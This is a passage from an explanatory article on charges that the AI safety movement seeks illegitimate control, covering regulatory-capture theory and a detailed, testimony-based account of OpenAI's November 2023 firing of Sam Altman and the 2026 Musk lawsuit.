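# Charges that the AI safety movement is itself seeking illegitimate control

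## The charges, who makes them and how they can be tested

The AI safety movement is the loose set of researchers, nonprofits, donors, forum communities and company staff who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members worry that people could lose control of AI systems or use them to do great harm. Governments began to take these warnings seriously in 2023, and since then critics have accused the movement of wanting power for itself.

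Critics make three forms of the accusation. The first is that safety advocates capture the officials who write the rules for AI, and that the rules then shut out smaller companies or serve the advocates' own ends. The second concerns companies, where people close to the movement have sat on boards. The critics' main example is the OpenAI board's firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The third and broadest is that a small group, sure that it alone understands the danger, wants to decide who may build AI, who may use it and for what.

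People have used the term "power grab" for a boardroom vote, a plan to stop AI development everywhere and a law that followed public hearings. These have little else in common, so testing the charges requires different evidence for each.

### The movement and its accusers

The movement has no single leadership and no agreed policy. Much of its money and many of its staff come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, though many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and have nothing to do with AI. Some safety researchers help to train the most capable models at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, while some campaigners want all such training to stop. Some members would like a government agency to license developers, and others trust governments with AI no more than they trust companies. Claims about what the movement wants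 are therefore usually false of some of its members. Anyone who cites a donor's conduct as evidence against a campaigner, or a company's lobbying as evidence against an academic, has to show how the two are connected.

Much also depends on whom a critic counts as part of the movement. Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, included technology chief executives alongside AI researchers, and described the whole group as "proposing industry-friendly solutions" to regulators. They distinguished this group from what they called "AI Doomism", citing as an example an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of extinction for many years. The movement looks more like an industry lobby when the executives are included.

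The AI safety movement's accusers fall roughly into three groups. The first, accelerationists, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and regard most safety rules as harmful. They fear that frightened lawmakers will delay its benefits and leave a few officials or favoured firms in charge of it. Their best-known statement is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in October 2023.

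AI ethics critics are scholars and activists who stress the harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, and the power of the firms that build it. They distrust talk of extinction because they expect it to draw attention away from those harms and to make the firms' executives look like the natural people to write the rules. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, borrows the political scientist Deborah Stone's idea that defining a problem is already a political act, because the definition settles what gets attention. The same idea underlies much of the critics' distrust.

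The industry figures are mostly executives and investors, many with a stake in start-ups or in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. They fear rules that only the largest developers can afford to obey. One of them, David Sacks, made the charge while advising President Trump on AI at the White House. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how such rules could hurt small firms unintentionally. A law that applies to every model above a fixed threshold covers only the leading companies at first. As the technology advances, smaller firms' models also cross the threshold, and those firms may be unable to comply.

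Some people fear both catastrophe and control. Ball, for example, thinks the most advanced systems need oversight, but he argues against a central government regulator and doubts that any set of actors should have absolute control over AI. To support that doubt, he cites Andreessen and Senator Ted Cruz, as well as Pieter Verdegem, an academic who would replace "AI capitalism" with a commons.

### What regulatory capture means

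Most charges about government rest on an idea from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that only the state may lawfully coerce, which makes it valuable to any business that can influence it. Cash subsidies attract newcomers who take a share, so a business usually gains more from control over the entry of rivals. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

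His most detailed evidence came from the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and therefore competed with the railroad, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served only one station could carry 14,000. Concern about road damage cannot explain that difference. A feature that doesn't fit a rule's stated purpose is much better evidence than the fact that somebody gained from the rule.

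Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Later scholars applied it to his idea and broadened it. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews how interests influence regulators, including through revolving doors (officials moving to industry jobs and back), lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure. Goanta and colleagues, who draw on that review, define capture as the process that turns regulation away from the public interest and towards that of specific groups. By that definition, advocacy groups can capture regulators just as companies can. Stigler's own theory fits such groups poorly. According to ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, even Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, admits that it has no role for public-interest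 advocates such as Greenpeace.

### What an accuser has to prove

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) thought that scholars and journalists alleged regulatory capture far too easily, and they proposed a standard of proof. An accuser should first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that evidence or argument could prove the claim wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards a special interest. Finally, the accuser should give evidence that the special interest intended this shift, acted on that intention, and plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

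Some famous cases fail the test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and it would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss argue that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though generations of writers have quoted it as proof that capture happened. Similarly, an embarrassing email from an AI company or a foundation can establish intent, but whoever alleges capture still has to show what the regulator did.

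Another textbook example is the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which established stations supposedly brought about to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study of the record found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

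The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it will miss some real cases. With AI, what is hard to prove also depends on who is accused. A company's gain from a rule is easy to see, but the accuser has to establish intent. An advocacy group usually states its intent on its website, but it is hard to establish whether the rule it wants serves the public interest. For example, whether a one-year delay to new models is justified depends on whether those models might kill a great many people. Two observers could therefore agree about every meeting, donation and draft bill and still disagree about whether capture had occurred. Carpenter and Moss do allow for capture by activists, who may value some good, such as safety or the environment, more highly than the public does. This version of the charge seems to fit the safety movement best, but anyone who makes it should estimate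 how much safety the public wants.

Goanta and colleagues raise a reasonable worry, but their evidence falls well short of the standard. In 2023 they warned of capture by "visible voices in industry and academia alike", meaning the AI ethics movement as well as the safety movement. Their evidence was largely that, soon after a public letter about existential risk, the United States and the European Union agreed to draw up a code of conduct within weeks, and Britain announced a global summit. This timing suggests that officials were responding to the news, but it is weak evidence that the response harmed the public or that the signatories designed it. Goanta and colleagues do call capture a danger rather than an established fact.

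Proving a charge would not settle what to do about it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the risk of capture justifies a general presumption against new technology laws. In his account, legislators panic, the best-organised companies shape the resulting statute, and those companies then face less competition. He would rather rely on the existing law of contract, fraud and liability for harm. His argument does not depend on anyone in the safety movement wanting power, so it is harder to dismiss than the cruder accusations.

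Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak when special influence reduces a rule's net benefits but leaves the rule worth having, and they think the sensible response is to repair the rule. Capture is strong when the influence reduces net benefits so much that the rule is no longer worth having, and only then do they think it right to scrap or replace the whole scheme. They suspect that strong capture is rare, but their cases come mostly from established American agencies and may be a poor guide to a new AI regulator that has no habit of resisting such influence.

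Carpenter and Moss add that firms today probably use their influence to weaken regulation more often than to build barriers against rivals, and they call the result corrosive capture. This matters for judging the accusers, because an investor who lobbies against an AI law on behalf of the start-ups he owns is open to the same charge as a company that lobbies for one.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and motives

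Sincere advocates and people who stand to profit often want the same rule. In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of coalition in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, like it because it removes their lawful competitors for one day a week. Yandle arrived at the idea after reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, when he was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones.

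In the usual application to AI, the Baptists are people who fear catastrophe and the bootleggers are large developers that can absorb the cost of compliance. The analogy applies equally well to the other side, with sincere believers in open technology as the Baptists and companies that would save on compliance as the bootleggers. Neither coalition requires a conspiracy, since its two groups never have to meet.

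The bootleggers' profit does not make the Baptists insincere or the law bad. Stigler encouraged people to think otherwise, holding that one should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Another economist, Roger Noll, objected that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. A safety researcher paid by worried donors benefits when people are alarmed about AI, and a venture capitalist with money in AI benefits when they are not. Those interests are a reason to check what each of them says, but it may still be true.

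Letting a good motive excuse the means is just as easy a mistake. Sincere Baptists would still have no right to bribe the legislature or alter the statute after the vote. People who believe they are preventing the end of the world may even feel fewer scruples than a bootlegger, who knows he is only after money.

### Four questions

Neither benefit nor motive is enough to show whether a charge is true, so a fair test must also look at conduct. Readers can ask four questions about any act that critics call a grab for control.

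One test is whether the accused had the authority to do what they did. A legislature may pass a law, and a company's board may ordinarily dismiss the chief executive. An act within such powers can be foolish or badly handled without being an illegitimate seizure of power. Many accusations of a takeover turn out to be complaints that somebody made an unwise decision they were entitled to make.

One test is whether the accused acted openly. Carpenter and Moss observe that efforts to sway regulators are hard to document, and that people who allege capture very often do not address intent or action. Published funding and public testimony let outsiders check both intent and action. Boards and diplomats sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, so it does not prove guilt, but those who choose it have more to explain.

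Asking who gains helps an investigator decide where to look. The answer should cover jobs, status and influence as well as money and market share, and it should include what the accusers stand to gain.

One of the four questions is whether anyone can check or undo the act. Moss and Carpenter credit courts, the press and the duty of American agencies to invite public comment on draft rules with limiting regulatory capture. Dickinson worries that agencies increasingly avoid formal rulemaking and rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which escape much of that scrutiny. This question probably deserves the most weight, because the ability to check or undo an act limits the damage when the answers to the other three are bad. Nobody could undo a permanent monopoly over the most powerful technology in the world, whereas a later legislature can repeal a mistaken law.

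### From persuasion to seizure

Critics tend to use the same words for acts that differ greatly in seriousness. A scientist who publishes an argument or signs an open letter is trying to persuade people, who remain free to ignore it. Lobbying adds money, organisation and private access to officials. It is lawful and common, and *Brainrot* (2026) notes that think tanks, NGOs and academics all try to shape AI policy alongside the industry. Its dangers are hidden funding and unequal access, which disclosure partly addresses.

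Lobbying becomes capture when it repeatedly and deliberately turns policy against the public interest. It is not always easy to distinguish from persuasion. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases in which regulators absorb a special interest's outlook so thoroughly that they sincerely believe advancing its agenda serves the public. Critics could say this of officials who have spent years among safety researchers, or among technology investors. Carpenter and Moss apply their usual standard to these cases and count a shift in the climate of opinion as capture only if it harms the public and comes from deliberate efforts to shape opinion for private benefit. Under this test, an official who becomes frightened after reading the research on AI risk has been persuaded rather than captured.

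Seizure of power is an even more serious charge than regulatory capture. It means that people took control of an institution or a technology without authority, in a way that those affected cannot easily reverse. A captured regulator is still accountable, at least on paper, to a legislature and the courts, either of which may eventually correct it. The standard for capture is of little use in a dispute inside a company, where directors get their powers from corporate law and the company's charter. Whether directors seized control depends on what the law and the charter allowed them to do, and on who could overrule them.

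## Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would outperform people, benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit business to raise money, but in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled that business and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Critics who call his firing a takeover have at least a partial case if the directors wanted to slow AI development, but the episode looks much more like an ordinary dispute between a board and a chief executive if they fired him because they thought he was lying to them.

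For two years, the public had little information about the firing beyond anonymous accounts and a few interviews. Then several of the people involved testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charity he had helped fund. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

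### From 17 to 22 November

On 16 November 2023 four directors, Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Altman on a video call around midday on 17 November and announced the decision within the hour. In their statement, they said they had removed him because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board he had chaired. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned that day.

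Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The directors discussed taking him back and briefly talked with Anthropic about a merger. On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. On Monday, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

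By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

The directors said very little in public during those days. On the Sunday they added that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they gave no examples. One rumour that followed, from unnamed sources inside OpenAI, was that staff had warned the board about a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning called Q*. This fit the view that the directors had panicked about a dangerous machine. Toner later testified that no single event had caused the firing, which counts against the rumour.

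### The board and its majority

Earlier in 2023 the board had nine members, but three left that year: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist close to Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Their departures reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and another co-founder, and three outsiders. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington.

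In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He would not call it planning, because for most of that time it wasn't feasible. He agreed that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after departures from the board. His testimony makes it hard to present the firing as a sudden response to something the directors had just learned. It also shows that he had thought about votes, as people who want to remove a chief executive usually have to.

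The three departed directors might not have saved Altman. Zilis testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But after the firing she sent Altman a friendly message saying she had no idea what was going on. Her evidence calls for some caution because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

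Those who describe the firing as the work of effective altruists have Toner and McCauley in mind. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that funds much AI safety work, and OpenAI's lawyer raised the connection at Sutskever's deposition. Critics place McCauley in the same movement. Few people have called D'Angelo or Sutskever effective altruists. But Sutskever worries about dangerous AI and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, so on a broad definition he belongs to the safety movement. D'Angelo is the hardest of the four to fit into this account, yet the motion needed his vote as much as anyone's because Altman and Brockman were on the other side.

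### Sutskever's memo

The most detailed evidence of what the directors had been told is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had already voiced these concerns to the three directors, who then asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions, and he sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

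Most of the complaints discussed at the deposition concern management. Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also brought up an old dispute with Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these terms. He told the lawyers that Altman should have rejected them outright, which makes it unlikely that Sutskever was secretly working for Anthropic.

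The memo is much weaker as evidence that Altman did what Sutskever alleged. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not talk to several other people whose experiences he described, and he said this was because it had not occurred to him. He suggested in the memo colleagues the directors might question, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process that led to Altman's removal rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

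These failings matter less to the question of motive, which depends on what the directors believed. Three of them had read 52 pages from the company's chief scientist about dishonesty. Murati, the chief technology officer, had also approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing, according to New York Times reporter Isaac (2024).

Accounts of the memo differ in ways that affect how calculated the firing looks. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. The dossier and the memo may be different bundles of documents. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the jury he had collected evidence for the board for about a year, which would look like a campaign. His deposition supports a milder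 account, in which he considered removing Altman for a year or more and then received a request for screenshots.

### What the other witnesses said

Murati's recorded testimony, which the jury saw on 6 May 2026, largely supported the memo, as expected since the memo's screenshots came from her. She said Altman told different people opposite things, sometimes deceived her, and undermined her in her job. But she described her concerns as "completely management related", and she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

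Murati was already complaining more than a year before the firing, before ChatGPT came out. Field describes a document of 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which she objected to constant panic, shifting priorities and criticism that reached her through other people. She also complained that the company's main goal had become $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it.

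Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati became interim CEO but would not defend the decision to the staff, and she soon began working for Altman's return. Toner, who was bitter about this, said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust and that the company was at risk of falling apart (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

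*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Toner attributed the firing to a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She said the starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his worries. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. This had not surprised her, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she had concluded that Altman did not much want to help the board oversee him.

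McCauley's account was close to Toner's. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quoted her as saying that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and worries that senior leaders had brought to them. She said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

All of these witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and had reason to defend their decision. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that could gain from OpenAI's troubles, but Sutskever told the court that he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he could lose a great deal by damaging the company. The four accounts are also not fully independent, since much of what the directors believed came from Murati through Sutskever. The failure to tell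 the board about ChatGPT is an exception, because Toner and Zilis both described it from their own experience as directors.

### Complaints about candour and complaints about safety

Three weeks after the firing, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that it had been about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). She gave examples on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT or disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The last example is compatible with her earlier statement if she was objecting to the inaccuracy, though some readers took it as a change of story.

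Candour and safety overlap most clearly in an episode involving the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed OpenAI's models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip this review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode. The model was identified at his deposition as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the firing.

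At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which nobody has established. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. The sworn evidence therefore supports the claim that Altman misreported what the lawyers had said, but it does not show that any model was released without a safety review, let alone a dangerous one.

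In another incident, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the panel had evaluated it. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, carried a report naming this as one of the warning signs that led to the firing. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified about the incident. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the trial, she thought the model had posed no great risk but worried about the precedent, because she wanted the company to have procedures it followed reliably by the time the technology became more powerful.

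Neither complaint depended on a particular model being about to cause a disaster. A nonprofit board cannot inspect a model itself, so it depends on what executives tell it. McCauley said that OpenAI's structure only worked if the leadership kept the directors informed, and that the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who expects very powerful AI within a few years would see a chief executive who is not fully truthful about a review panel as a safety problem, even if every product so far has been harmless.

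Someone with no opinion about extinction risk could reach the same conclusion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on how nonprofits work, said a board could not accept the conduct Molo described even if the model proved safe. He assumed Molo's facts were true, which was never decided. His reasoning would apply equally to a hospital whose director misled the trustees about an inspection.

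### Altman's denials, the WilmerHale review and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that he lied to them or misled them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He was denying intent, and a chief executive can leave his directors badly informed without meaning to deceive them. Some of what Toner described could have happened that way, but the claim about the legal team is harder to explain as an oversight.

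The investigation Altman had agreed to in November 2023 ended the following March. WilmerHale, the law firm Taylor and Summers had hired to conduct it, concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". He then rejoined the board. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

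This finding would be the best single piece of evidence against the idea of a safety coup if outsiders could examine it. OpenAI released no written report, though many employees and executives had expected one, according to the New Yorker. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputed this. Zilis complained at the trial that the public had never learned what the investigators found. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to assure customers that its products had nothing to do with the affair. The investigation concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, which leaves open whether it could have justified removing him.

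The verdict in Musk's case settles even less about the firing. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The statute of limitations barred the claims for breach of charitable trust and for restitution, and the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed with the first of these, according to a report quoted in *Can They Both Lose* (2026) by the blogger Atrios. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

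Goldman (2026) noted on the day of the verdict, in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The firing was not among the claims. Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility, but the jury did not need to decide whether they were right. The court therefore neither cleared Altman of lying nor vindicated the old board. Bloomberg Law later reported that the dispute was heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

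### Three explanations compared

People have explained the firing as a safety coup, a dispute about honesty and oversight, or a quarrel among ambitious executives. Each explanation leads one to expect different things.

| Explanation | Who would have started it | What the complaints would be about | What the board would have done next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety coup | People alarmed about AI, with Toner and McCauley at the centre | A dangerous model, or the speed of development | Put a cautious outsider in charge and delay products |
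| Governance dispute | Anyone who depended on Altman's word, whatever they thought about AI | What Altman told directors and executives, and what he left out | Appoint someone the directors trusted and otherwise carry on |
| Executive rivalry | Colleagues with a grievance or hopes of promotion | Roles, blame and influence inside the company | Give the complainers more power |

The best evidence for a safety coup comes from the night of 19 November. In text messages that Field describes, Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit, and that they just didn't want his "hand on agi". Sutskever recalled a meeting that weekend at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied to the effect that this would be consistent with the mission. The directors did not put the company's survival first, and their willingness to talk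 to Anthropic also suggests this.

Still, Murati's message was a hurried, second-hand summary. It could mean that the directors did not want anyone to build AGI quickly, or that they did not want Altman to be in charge of it. The rest of the evidence favours the second reading. The directors replaced Altman with Murati, who had led the company's technical work under him and had not asked for anything to be slowed down. Her successor, Shear, said he wanted to commercialise OpenAI's products and had the board's support in doing so. He held the job for only a few days, so nobody can say what the directors would have done with more time.

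The coup theory also depends on Toner and McCauley having led a united faction, and the evidence for that is poor. Sutskever started the discussion, and he said he had not often dealt with either of them in 2023 before raising his concerns. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her position with Altman, and at one point supported her removal.

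That paper fits better with a story about personal conflict. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman reacted by lying to other directors to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing firing him. She therefore had a personal reason to act and, if her account is right, a new example of the dishonesty she complained of. She may also have had a tactical reason, because replacing her with a friend of Altman's would have split the board three against three. No witness has said that this was why the directors hurried, but it would help explain why they did not investigate first.

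The executives also had grievances. According to press reports in 2023, Altman reduced Sutskever's role that October, and the memo includes a complaint that Altman had played Pachocki off against him. But the reduced role cannot have started Sutskever's opposition, because by his own account he had been considering Altman's removal since the autumn of 2022 or earlier. He also had no obvious financial motive, since his vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time of the firing, which put a planned share sale at risk. Murati became interim chief executive, but Toner testified that Murati did not want the post unless the board could make the decision look legitimate. Within three days, Murati was texting Altman that she hoped Nadella could help undo what the board had done. Rivalry explains much of how the complaints arose and reached the board, but it explains less well why D'Angelo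 and McCauley voted to fire Altman, since they had no executive careers at OpenAI to advance.

A dispute about honesty and oversight fits the record best. The directors gave the same reason on the first day, before they could see how the public would react, as they gave under oath two and a half years later. People with quite different views on AI made similar complaints, some dating from 2022. The safety concerns mainly explain why the directors took the matter so seriously. They believed OpenAI might build something extremely dangerous, so they were less willing than most boards to keep a successful chief executive they did not trust.

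This explanation is open to doubt because it comes largely from the people who fired Altman, and it flatters them. If the directors acted out of concern about his honesty, one would also expect them to have checked the allegations. But Sutskever could recall no discussion of interviewing the people he had named in his memo, and the directors gave Altman no chance to answer before they signed. Inexperience and fear of Altman's influence are probably enough to explain this, and Sutskever's testimony supports both. But because the directors acted in haste, they had little they could show the employees and investors who asked that weekend what Altman had lied about.

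## Whether the firing was a takeover attempt

Directors with an honest complaint about a chief executive can still exceed their powers or use them for somebody else's benefit. Within a day of the firing, Altman's allies were accusing the board of a coup. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". The word implies that four directors took something they had no right to take, so whether it is accurate depends largely on who legally controlled OpenAI.

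### The board's legal powers

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors and can vote them out. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controlled a for-profit company, which controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Microsoft and other investors had put money into that business, but this gave them no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. McCauley, who became a director in 2018, said the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

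A nonprofit has no owners. Schizer, the former law school dean who testified for Musk's side, told the jury that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee the staff rather than manage the organisation themselves, and one of their most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If they conclude that he is not advancing the mission, Schizer said, it is appropriate to dismiss him. Schizer charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is a standard account of how nonprofit boards work.

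OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Four of the six directors could therefore remove both Altman and Brockman from the board, and they did not have to tell even Brockman, the chairman, beforehand. Altman had told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. The same bylaw would have allowed him to remove Toner that autumn if he had found enough votes.

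The four directors had the authority to fire Altman. It is reasonable to object to a structure that gave four people this much power over a company worth about $80 billion, but OpenAI's founders, including Altman, chose it to keep investors from taking control.

As directors of a charity, the board members were not allowed to give its assets away or vote to enrich themselves, and a state attorney general could have taken them to court if they had. These limits matter more to what they discussed after the firing than to the firing itself.

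### Secrecy before and after the vote

Altman learned of his dismissal five to ten minutes before it took effect. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, and its executives reportedly heard one minute before the public did. The other investors had no advance notice.

Sutskever said he hid his memo because Altman would have put a stop to the discussions, and the same reason is the defence of this secrecy. His worry seems justified, since Altman got his job back within five days even without warning. With a week's warning, Altman would have needed to change only one director's mind to deprive the others of a majority.

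This defence covers only the period before the vote. Once the directors had signed, Altman could no longer block the firing, yet they still gave no examples of what he had done. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the firing was not a hostile takeover, and an internal memo said that it was not a response to "malfeasance". The directors may have had legal advice to keep quiet, or may have wanted to protect executives who had complained in confidence. But they were asking some 770 employees to trust a board that many of those employees hardly knew. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

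In *OpenAI*, a blog post about the deposition, Zvi argues that the firing would have worked if the people behind it had been open about their reasons from the start. He blames Murati and Sutskever as much as the rest of the board, because neither would explain their complaints to the staff. Nobody can know whether he is right. Many employees had money at stake, and an honest explanation built on Murati's screenshots might have seemed weak to them.

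The directors had at least one better option. They could have put Altman on leave and hired a law firm to investigate him, which is roughly what the next board did after he returned. That would have given them findings to publish, although Altman would still have had time to organise against the board.

### The merger talks with Anthropic

The best evidence for the takeover charge is that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after the firing. Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister and co-founder, Daniela. Sutskever remembered the Anthropic side being excited about the idea and also raising practical difficulties. He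 was "very unhappy" about it, but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner seemed to him the most supportive.

The Amodeis had left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 over how to run an AI company given the technology's risks, and the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left, as The Information reported. OpenAI's lawyer also used the deposition to trace a personal connection between Toner and the Amodeis through Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and, like Toner, had been associated with Open Philanthropy. Toner had also praised Anthropic in print a few weeks before the firing. Someone who knew only these facts could reasonably suspect that the directors had removed Altman to give their friends control of OpenAI.

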